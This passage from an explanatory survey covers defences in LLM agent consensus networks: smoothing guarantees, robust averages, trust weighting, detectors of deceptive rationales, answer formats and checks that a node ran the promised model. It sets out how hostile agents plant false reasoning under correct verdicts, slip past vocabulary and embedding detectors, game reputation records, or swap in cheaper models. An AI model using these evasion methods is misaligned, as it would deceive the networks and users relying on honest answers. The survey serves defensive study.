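2. Software creates 1,000 variants by replacing random words with synonyms.
3. An encoder embeds the variants, and the software keeps only the largest cluster, to remove variants whose meaning has drifted.
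4. A language model classifies the remaining variants, and the most common label wins.

The formula for the guarantee multiplies Δ by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that represents how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. In the example above, a γ of 0.5 would extend the guarantee from one word to three.

On average, the guarantee covered 1.58 changed words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. These counts apply to the shortened text, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes that affect which words the language model keeps. The choice of γ also matters, because a synonym hides an attacker's word less completely than a blank does. If the attacker writes "dust", a synonym still carries the false claim. In separate tests with a different model, two standard attack programs still succeeded 27% to 41% of the time.

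Other guarantees cover different edits. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) covers replacing any word with any other, up to a set share of the text. At 5%, that would be two words in a 40-word rationale. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) lists some methods that cover synonym swaps and others that cover insertions, deletions and changes of word order.

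All of these guarantees cover only texts that stay close to a given original. A hostile committee member writes a new answer, which may share few words with any honest one, so a guarantee against one or two changed words does not cover it.

Tolerating arbitrary word changes would be harmful in a test of equivalence. The true sentence "The plant closed for 12 days" and the false sentence "The plant closed for 21 days" differ by one word. If a test accepts the true sentence as equivalent to itself, and no single word change can alter the result, it must also accept the false one. Restricting the guarantee to synonyms avoids this only if the synonyms mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues illustrate the fragility of language models with two versions of a sentence, one calling an airline's response to delays "thoughtful" and the other calling it "polite". The model labels the first positive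 and the second mixed, and a human reader might do the same.

### Smoothing between agents

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, apply smoothing to agents that must agree on a number between 0 and 1. Each agent uses a language model to update its number after seeing its neighbours' numbers. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to these inputs and repeats the request. Let p_A be the probability that the model's decision falls in its most likely range, and p_B the probability for the next most likely range. The most likely range stays the same as long as the total change in the inputs, measured as a straight-line distance, is less than

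r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then r is 0.13. One neighbour could misreport its number by just under 0.13, or four neighbours by just under 0.064 each.

Hu and colleagues report that the method stopped false values from spreading in simulations. However, the theorem concerns the most likely range, while the agents average the samples after removing the extremes, and this average can fall in a different range. The agents also take more samples when the early replies vary, so they least check a liar who always repeats the same false number. Because the guarantee applies to numbers, it would cover text only if there were a limit on how much rewriting an answer could change those numbers.

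### What robust averages resist

Robust averages are designed to limit the influence of hostile inputs. They include the median and two rules described earlier, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The geometric median extends the median to embeddings and other lists of numbers.

Suppose eight honest evaluators give an answer scores of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, which average 6. Two hostile evaluators want to raise the result. The trimmed mean removes the two highest and two lowest scores.

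| Hostile scores | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 and 100 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 and 8 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The robust rules stop the absurd scores from dominating the result, but two plausible scores of 8 raise it just as much as two scores of 100. If the pass mark is 6.5, the attackers succeed either way. When each score is a single number, as here, the geometric median is the same as the median.

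In the benchmark with changed verdicts, Xu and Ounis measured how far hostile answers pulled the geometric median from the honest centre. Without filtering, the median moved by 0.93 degrees when 10% of the answers were hostile, 1.85 degrees at 20% and 3.60 degrees at 30%. Removing outlying answers beforehand reduced the shift at 30% to 0.31 degrees.

Filtering had the opposite effect in the main experiment on climate claims. The geometric median of the filtered cluster lay 5.3 to 5.5 degrees from the honest centre, compared with about 4.3 degrees for everyone who gave the winning verdict, because the filter removed honest answers that would have helped balance the average. These shifts are all small compared with the protocol's threshold of 37 degrees, so the average is fairly safe, but this does not protect anyone who reads a false rationale.

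Some agreement protocols guarantee that the result will lie in the *convex hull* of the honest inputs, the region those inputs enclose. This guarantee is weak because it covers the average and not the texts that the protocol accepts. Xu and Ounis consider it almost empty for a different reason. They think honest answers are so scattered that the attacks also lie inside the hull. This is unlikely to be literally true, because eight answers enclose a region of at most seven dimensions, while a CRSE embedding has 512, so a separately written attack would almost never fall exactly inside.

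Xu and Ounis also compared several rules on the same 50 tasks, with attackers who usually tried to change the verdict. As before, a wrong verdict is one that differs from the most common honest verdict.

| Rule | Tasks with a result, static / rushing | Wrong verdicts, static / rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45 / 47 | 0 / 0 |
| Geometric median of all answers | 50 / 50 | 2 / 3 |
| Geometric median after an angular filter | 50 / 50 | 4 / 4 |
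| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 50 / 50 | 6 / 6 |

The majority vote avoided errors partly by giving no result on three to five tasks. The unfiltered geometric median could have made all its errors on those tasks, so the data do not show that it is worse than the majority vote, but they also give no reason to prefer it.

### Robust scores for whole answers

Robust averages can also combine evaluators' scores. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) propose DecentLLMs, a system with no leader. Several workers answer the same question, and evaluators give each answer 0 to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' lists of five scores using the geometric median, then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

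On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the correct answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a protocol that needs a two-thirds vote and 50 for one that needs a simple majority, but they did not run either protocol. They assumed that voters would accept a leader's answer ranked about a third of the way or halfway down the list, and much of the advantage comes from that assumption.

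One test of DecentLLMs' resistance to attack used a single question and added hostile evaluators to eight honest ones. The hostile evaluators gave the hostile worker's answer 100 points and every other answer zero. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators, but it chose the hostile answer with seven, even though they were a minority of the 15 evaluators.

This probably happens because each list of scores pulls on the geometric median with equal strength, however far away it is. Seven identical hostile lists pull with a combined strength of seven. Eight honest lists reach a strength of eight only if they all pull in exactly the same direction, and they partly cancel each other out when the evaluators disagree. If their combined pull is below seven, the geometric median lands on the hostile list. In this example, the ordinary median of the total scores would have resisted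 the attack, giving 66 points to each of the two best answers, both correct, and 39 to the hostile one.

The hostile answer was also easy to reject. Jo and Park created hostile answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random, and no honest evaluator gave this one more than 39 points. An honest worker's wrong answer to the same question was much more convincing, with scores from honest evaluators ranging from 49 to 100. If that answer had come from an attacker, a single hostile evaluator could have made it win under the ordinary median, by 85 points to 84. Jo and Park warn that widely varying honest scores leave room for manipulation. The tests of the robust version of Proof of Quality, described earlier, also lacked answers written to mislead honest evaluators.

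Self-Anchored Consensus (2026) has agents filter and refine answers without a central coordinator. It relies on a communication network with enough links that a limited number of hostile agents cannot isolate honest ones. Xu and Ounis report that it restores accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions when some agents are hostile. Accuracy on these questions does not measure whether the reasoning given with a correct answer is false.

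### Weighting participants by trust

A network can give more weight to trusted participants. The simplest measure of trust, a participant's stated confidence, is easy to abuse because an attacker can always claim to be certain. In the comparison above, confidence-weighted voting made six errors under each kind of attack. The majority vote reached no result on just three to five tasks, so at least some of these errors were on tasks that the majority vote decided correctly.

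A system can instead base trust on each participant's record. Jo and Park describe a rival system, Trusted MultiLLMN, that weights votes by reputation and accepts an answer once more than two-thirds of the weight supports it. Weighting also helped in the tests of Semantic Quorum Assurance described earlier, but nobody in those tests was trying to exploit the weights.

A record becomes circular when it measures agreement with results that the same participants helped to decide. Suppose five validators start with a weight of 1, and anyone who disagrees with the result loses half of their weight. Three of them wrongly accept a false answer. The other two reject it, lose the vote and drop to 0.5 each. If the same thing happens again, they drop to 0.25. On the third false answer, one of the three notices the error, so three of the five now reject it. Their combined weight is 1.5, against 2 for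 the two who accept it, so the network accepts the false answer. With equal votes, the network would have rejected it.

An attacker can exploit this by voting honestly on easy questions to build up weight, then using that weight on the questions that matter to it. A verdict-preserving attacker does not need to wait, because it always votes with the majority and so appears perfectly reliable in any record based on verdicts.

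Test questions with known answers would remove this circularity, because a participant's weight would no longer depend on what the others said. But the attacker must not be able to recognise the test questions, and someone must check the reasoning as well as the verdict.

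## Does it help to compare something other than meaning?

The checks described so far are all meant to measure what an answer means. A network could instead compare the answer's words, compare a few fixed fields, or check the computation that produced the answer. Some of these simpler checks catch more attacks than an encoder does, but each leaves something unchecked.

### Five detectors on the same attacks

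Xu and Ounis tested five ways of spotting the verdict-preserving attacks described earlier. Each one gives an answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more suspicious:

- *Embedding distance* is the angle between the answer's CRSE embedding and the centre of the honest answers.
- *Vocabulary* measures how much an answer's words differ from those that most other participants used.
- *Evidence* makes the same comparison with the identifiers of the evidence each answer cites.
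- *Judge* has GPT-4o read the claim, the evidence and the answer, and rate how poorly the evidence supports the reasoning.
- *NLI* compares each sentence of the rationale with the cited evidence and takes the highest probability of a contradiction.

Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at 5% false alarms.

| Detector | Tasks | Scope shift, plain | Scope shift, imitating | Reasoning substitution, plain | Reasoning substitution, imitating |
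|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 50 | 0.631 / 0% | 0.621 / 2% | 0.744 / 6% | 0.724 / 8% |
| Vocabulary | 50 | 0.900 / 38% | 0.865 / 40% | 0.982 / 80% | 0.963 / 68% |
| Evidence | 50 | 0.565 / 0% | 0.569 / 0% | 0.614 / 0% | 0.552 / 0% |
| Judge | 10 | 0.807 / 30% | 0.775 / 10% | 0.877 / 40% | 0.859 / 50% |
| NLI, both styles pooled | 10 | 0.654 / 25% | (pooled) | 0.651 / 5% | (pooled) |

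The rows with 50 tasks use 50 attacks per column and 400 honest answers. The judge was tested on only ten attacks per column and 40 honest answers, so a single attack changes its detection rate by ten points. Its 30% detection rate on plain scope shifts is therefore not statistically different from the vocabulary score's 38%. The vocabulary score's lead over the encoder is much too large to be due to chance.

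Comparing evidence identifiers failed because the attackers cited only real evidence for the claim. The NLI model probably did poorly because it was used to detect contradictions. A survey of a glacier's area doesn't contradict the statement that mining dust melted the ice, because the survey doesn't cover dust. A score based on missing entailment might have caught more of these attacks, but it would also have flagged honest answers that go slightly beyond their sources.

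### How the vocabulary score works

To score an answer, the software collects every word that appears in more than half of the *other* answers. It then compares this shared vocabulary with the words in the answer:

score = 1 − (number of words in both) / (number of words in either)

In this invented example, three honest participants and one attacker describe the glacier:

| Participant | Answer | Score |
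|---|---|---|
| A, honest | "surveys show the glacier lost a quarter of its area" | 0.20 |
| B, honest | "the glacier lost a quarter of its area by 2020" | 0.33 |
| C, honest | "the glacier lost three square kilometres of its area" | 0.54 |
| D, hostile | "surveys show mining dust melted a quarter of the glacier" | 0.62 |

For D, eight words appear in at least two of the other three answers: "the", "glacier", "lost", "a", "quarter", "of", "its" and "area". D uses five of them. D and this list together contain 13 different words, so the score is 1 − 5/13, or 0.62.

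C is honest and correct but looks almost as suspicious as D, because it gives the loss in square kilometres. D also makes C look worse, because it repeats "surveys" and "show" from A's answer and so adds them to the vocabulary that C is scored against. Without D, C would score 0.45.

Xu and Ounis point out that the vocabulary score counts every word, including the few that an attack changes, which an encoder tends to overlook. Telling the attackers to imitate honest answers lowered the AUROC by only 0.035 for scope shifts and 0.019 for reasoning substitutions.

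The experiment may have favoured the vocabulary score, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the honest answers. Honest answers from different models would probably share fewer words, which would make them look more suspicious.

The vocabulary score has an advantage regardless of how many attacks it catches, because any two computers that process the same texts get exactly the same result. Embeddings can differ slightly between computers, so when the protocol hashes them, the hashes may not match. Xu and Ounis estimate that with their rounding step, two computers would produce the same hash less than 1% of the time if the numbers in the embeddings differed by an average of 10⁻⁸. A step 10,000 times coarser would raise this to about 97%, even with larger differences, but could move the average embedding by around a fifth of the 0.65-radian threshold.

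### An attack nobody has tested

The score ignores word order, so an attacker can reorder the words of an honest text to change its meaning. "Lead levels fell after the plant closed" and "The plant closed after lead levels fell" contain the same seven words and get the same score, but the closure could have reduced the lead only in the first.

An attacker can also hide a few new words among many copied ones. If the shared vocabulary has 40 words, a rationale that uses all 40 and adds five of its own scores 1 − 40/45, or 0.11, which is lower than the score of any honest answer in the glacier example. A rushing attacker can read the shared vocabulary directly, and a static one can estimate it.

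Xu and Ounis did not test an attacker who copies words this way, so they call their ranking of the detectors provisional. They point out that having to reuse the honest vocabulary would at least limit what an attacker can write. A stronger attacker would probably weaken the vocabulary score more than the encoder, which already misses nearly everything.

### Can any filter work on free text?

The vocabulary result casts doubt on the claim, mentioned earlier, that no filter can work on free text this varied. In their abstract, Xu and Ounis limit the claim to filters based on embeddings, which fits their data. The broader version relies on the heavy overlap between honest answers and attacks in embedding distance and the judge's ratings, but answers that overlap on both measurements can still differ in vocabulary.

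No embedding radius could keep 90% of honest answers while excluding more than half of the attacks of any type. A vocabulary threshold that kept 95% of honest answers excluded 80% of the plain reasoning substitutions, 68% of the imitating ones, and fewer than half of the scope shifts. Xu and Ounis do not report results for a looser vocabulary threshold.

The data indicate that none of these detectors can reliably keep false reasoning out. If detections are independent, a detector that catches each scope shift 40% of the time will catch both attackers in a committee only 16% of the time, and one that catches each 80% of the time will catch both 64% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate and eight honest participants, a detector will also flag at least one honest answer in about a third of rounds.

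### Changing what participants may write

Restricting the answer format gives attackers less room to hide because honest participants' answers vary less. Xu and Ounis tested three formats on the same eight claims, with eight honest participants and two attackers for each claim. Distances are in radians from the honest centre.

| Format | What each participant writes | Honest median | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median |
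|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A verdict and up to 120 words of prose | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields | A verdict and set fields, such as the key quantity and the scope | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Short answer | Up to six words in reply to a factual question | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

The attacks stayed at about the same distance in all three formats, while the median distance for honest answers fell to about a twentieth of its free-text value. With short answers, any radius between 0.435 and 0.689 keeps 90% of honest answers and excludes more than half of the attacks. With fixed fields, only a radius between 0.626 and 0.674 does both, and with free text no radius does.

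Each format had only 16 attacks, and these were cruder than the scope shifts and reasoning substitutions in the main test. The attackers were told only to corrupt the reasoning. The distances can be compared across the three formats, but not with those from the main test.

A median of 0.020 means that at least half of the short answers were almost identical, so a protocol could compare the strings directly, without an encoder. Exact matching would still split off some honest answers, since one in ten lay 0.435 radians or more from the centre. A committee with eight honest members and a quorum of five can still reach quorum without three of them.

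Short answers also make an attack harder to hide. A six-word answer has little room for a false rationale, so an attacker has to give a wrong answer, which the honest majority can outvote.

The Sydney Harbour Bridge example shows how much the answer format matters. The five answers caused trouble because some gave a full date and others only a month or a year. If the question had asked for a four-digit year, A, B, C and D would all have answered 1932 and E would have answered 1923. Exact matching would then have given four votes for the right year, one more than the quorum.

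### Comparing decision fields

GenLayer's guide similarly advises developers to have validators extract structured data from a web page before comparing anything. If a language model's comparison proves too loose or too strict, the guide suggests comparing selected fields or numbers with ordinary code. Instructions hidden in the leader's text cannot manipulate such code, although hidden instructions can still manipulate the model that extracts the fields from the web page.

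A well-chosen field can prevent errors that a vague principle allows. In the hurricane example, a yes-or-no field for landfall would have forced validators to check the detail that decides the payout.

Comparing only certain fields still leaves everything else unchecked, including any explanation the contract stores. The explanation for a correct verdict that a glacier has shrunk could include a false statement about mining dust, which could then be used in the next dispute, perhaps one about the mine.

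Developers who want to keep the explanation can label it as the leader's unverified statement, or turn the most important parts of the reasoning into fields. A field for the cause of the ice loss, with "not stated in the evidence" as an option, would have exposed the claim about dust. But developers have to foresee which details will matter, and every extra field gives honest participants another chance to disagree.

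Some tasks have no suitable fields to compare. GenLayer gives the example of summaries, since two good ones can be completely different. Validators then have to judge the text against its source, with all the weaknesses of language model judges.

### What a semantic test adds to a majority vote

H-CSC has two ways to certify a result, but Xu and Ounis prove that it cannot certify more rounds than a vote alone if both methods must guarantee the honest verdict.

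As explained earlier, a vote guarantees the honest verdict if the winner leads by more than f, and a semantic cluster does so if it has more than (n + f)/2 members. Suppose a cluster has c members, with c > (n + f)/2. They all gave the same verdict, so at most n − c participants can have given any other. The winning verdict's lead is therefore

lead ≥ c − (n − c) = 2c − n > f

Every round that passes the semantic test would also pass the vote test, and its cluster is large enough for a quorum because n is at least 3f+1. Adding the semantic test therefore certifies no additional rounds, which explains the identical results in the 50-task experiment.

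Before Xu and Ounis found the proof, they had faced calls for a larger experiment to distinguish the two methods. They calculate that detecting a difference of two percentage points would take roughly 780 to 2,000 tasks. Even an experiment of that size would find no difference when both methods provide equal guarantees.

The proof uses only the fact that the members of a cluster share a verdict. It would also hold if the protocol formed clusters by vocabulary or entailment, so a better detector would not change the result.

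A semantic test could still help reject bad rationales within the winning group, which a vote count cannot do. But in the main experiment, it mostly rejected honest ones. H-CSC's certified groups kept 65% of honest answers, compared with 73% for a vote that certified everyone who gave the winning verdict.

### Auditing without the texts

H-CSC also stores the cluster's average embedding. Anyone who has the signed answers can calculate this themselves, but it could help an auditor who no longer has the answers, for instance because privacy rules required the network to delete them. If somebody gives the auditor an account of what the committee concluded and why, the auditor can encode that account and measure its distance from the stored average.

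Xu and Ounis tested this with 350 accounts of decisions on 50 claims. The accounts comprised 150 faithful paraphrases or summaries and 200 that kept the verdict but changed the scope or replaced the reasoning.

| What the record stores | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average embedding | 0.741 | 21% |
| Compact fingerprint of the shared vocabulary | 0.642 | 19% |
| List of cited evidence | 0.499 | 0% |
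| Hash of the texts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Verdict only | 0.500 | 0% |

A hash can confirm that a text is an exact copy, but not that a paraphrase is close to the original. The embedding can identify a close paraphrase, and here it did better than the vocabulary measure. The researchers had asked for paraphrases that shared as few words as possible with the originals, so a faithful one could score as dissimilar on vocabulary. The vocabulary measure's earlier success therefore depends on honest participants choosing similar words.

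The signal is too weak to decide whether an individual account is false. If one account in ten were false, only about a third of the accounts the auditor flagged would be false. Scope shifts (AUROC 0.617) were again harder to detect than replaced reasoning (0.770). Xu and Ounis also built each average from honest answers only, whereas real clusters may include hostile ones.

### Checking the computation

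A network can also ignore the content of an answer and check whether the node ran the model it promised. This was the problem in Gaia, where comparing embeddings worked poorly on single answers. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, check the numbers inside the model instead:

1. While the node writes its answer, it saves the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden state, the numbers from which the model chooses the next token. It does this once every 32 tokens.
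2. It encodes these values as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes. Storing the full hidden states for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.
3. A checker runs the promised model over the finished text. Because all the words are already known, the model can process them together, up to 100 times faster than it wrote them.
4. The checker compares its own largest values with the saved ones and allows for small rounding differences.

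The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In tests with four models and 2,000 prompts, it accepted every answer from the promised model and rejected every answer from a different one. It also detected hidden instructions added to the prompt, such as one to always praise tacos. By comparison, Ong and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about three weeks.

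VeriLLM, which chooses checkers at random, uses the same shortcut of processing a finished text in one pass. To stop checkers from skipping the work and filling in the numbers later, Wang and colleagues require each one to commit to its calculated values before learning which of them it will have to reveal.

They tested this on one model with seven billion parameters. When an Apple computer and an Nvidia graphics card both ran the full model, 1,240 of 3,584 values matched exactly. When one of them ran a compressed version, only 29 did. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the resources needed to produce an answer. In their timings, it took 2.4% of the total time for a request, or 3.5% including the blockchain steps. These figures measure delay, and the total computation grows with the number of checkers.

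Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC does not check how the node chose each token. A node could therefore write the answer with a model that needs less compute, run the promised model over the text, and submit values that pass. A dishonest committee member could do the same with a false rationale written by hand.

VeriLLM partly closes this gap by checking whether the reported token is the model's most probable token. This works only if the node must always choose the most probable token. If checkers applied the test to every token and knew the exact prompt, an attacker would have to submit the model's output instead of writing its own text.

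Even then, the model could misread the evidence, invent a cause or repeat a false statement from a web page. The check would confirm only that the right software produced the text. Checkers also need a copy of the model, which rules out models whose developers keep the parameters private.

These methods could still support the defences described earlier. A committee of different models offers little protection if several members secretly run the same cheap model, and checking the computation would expose them.
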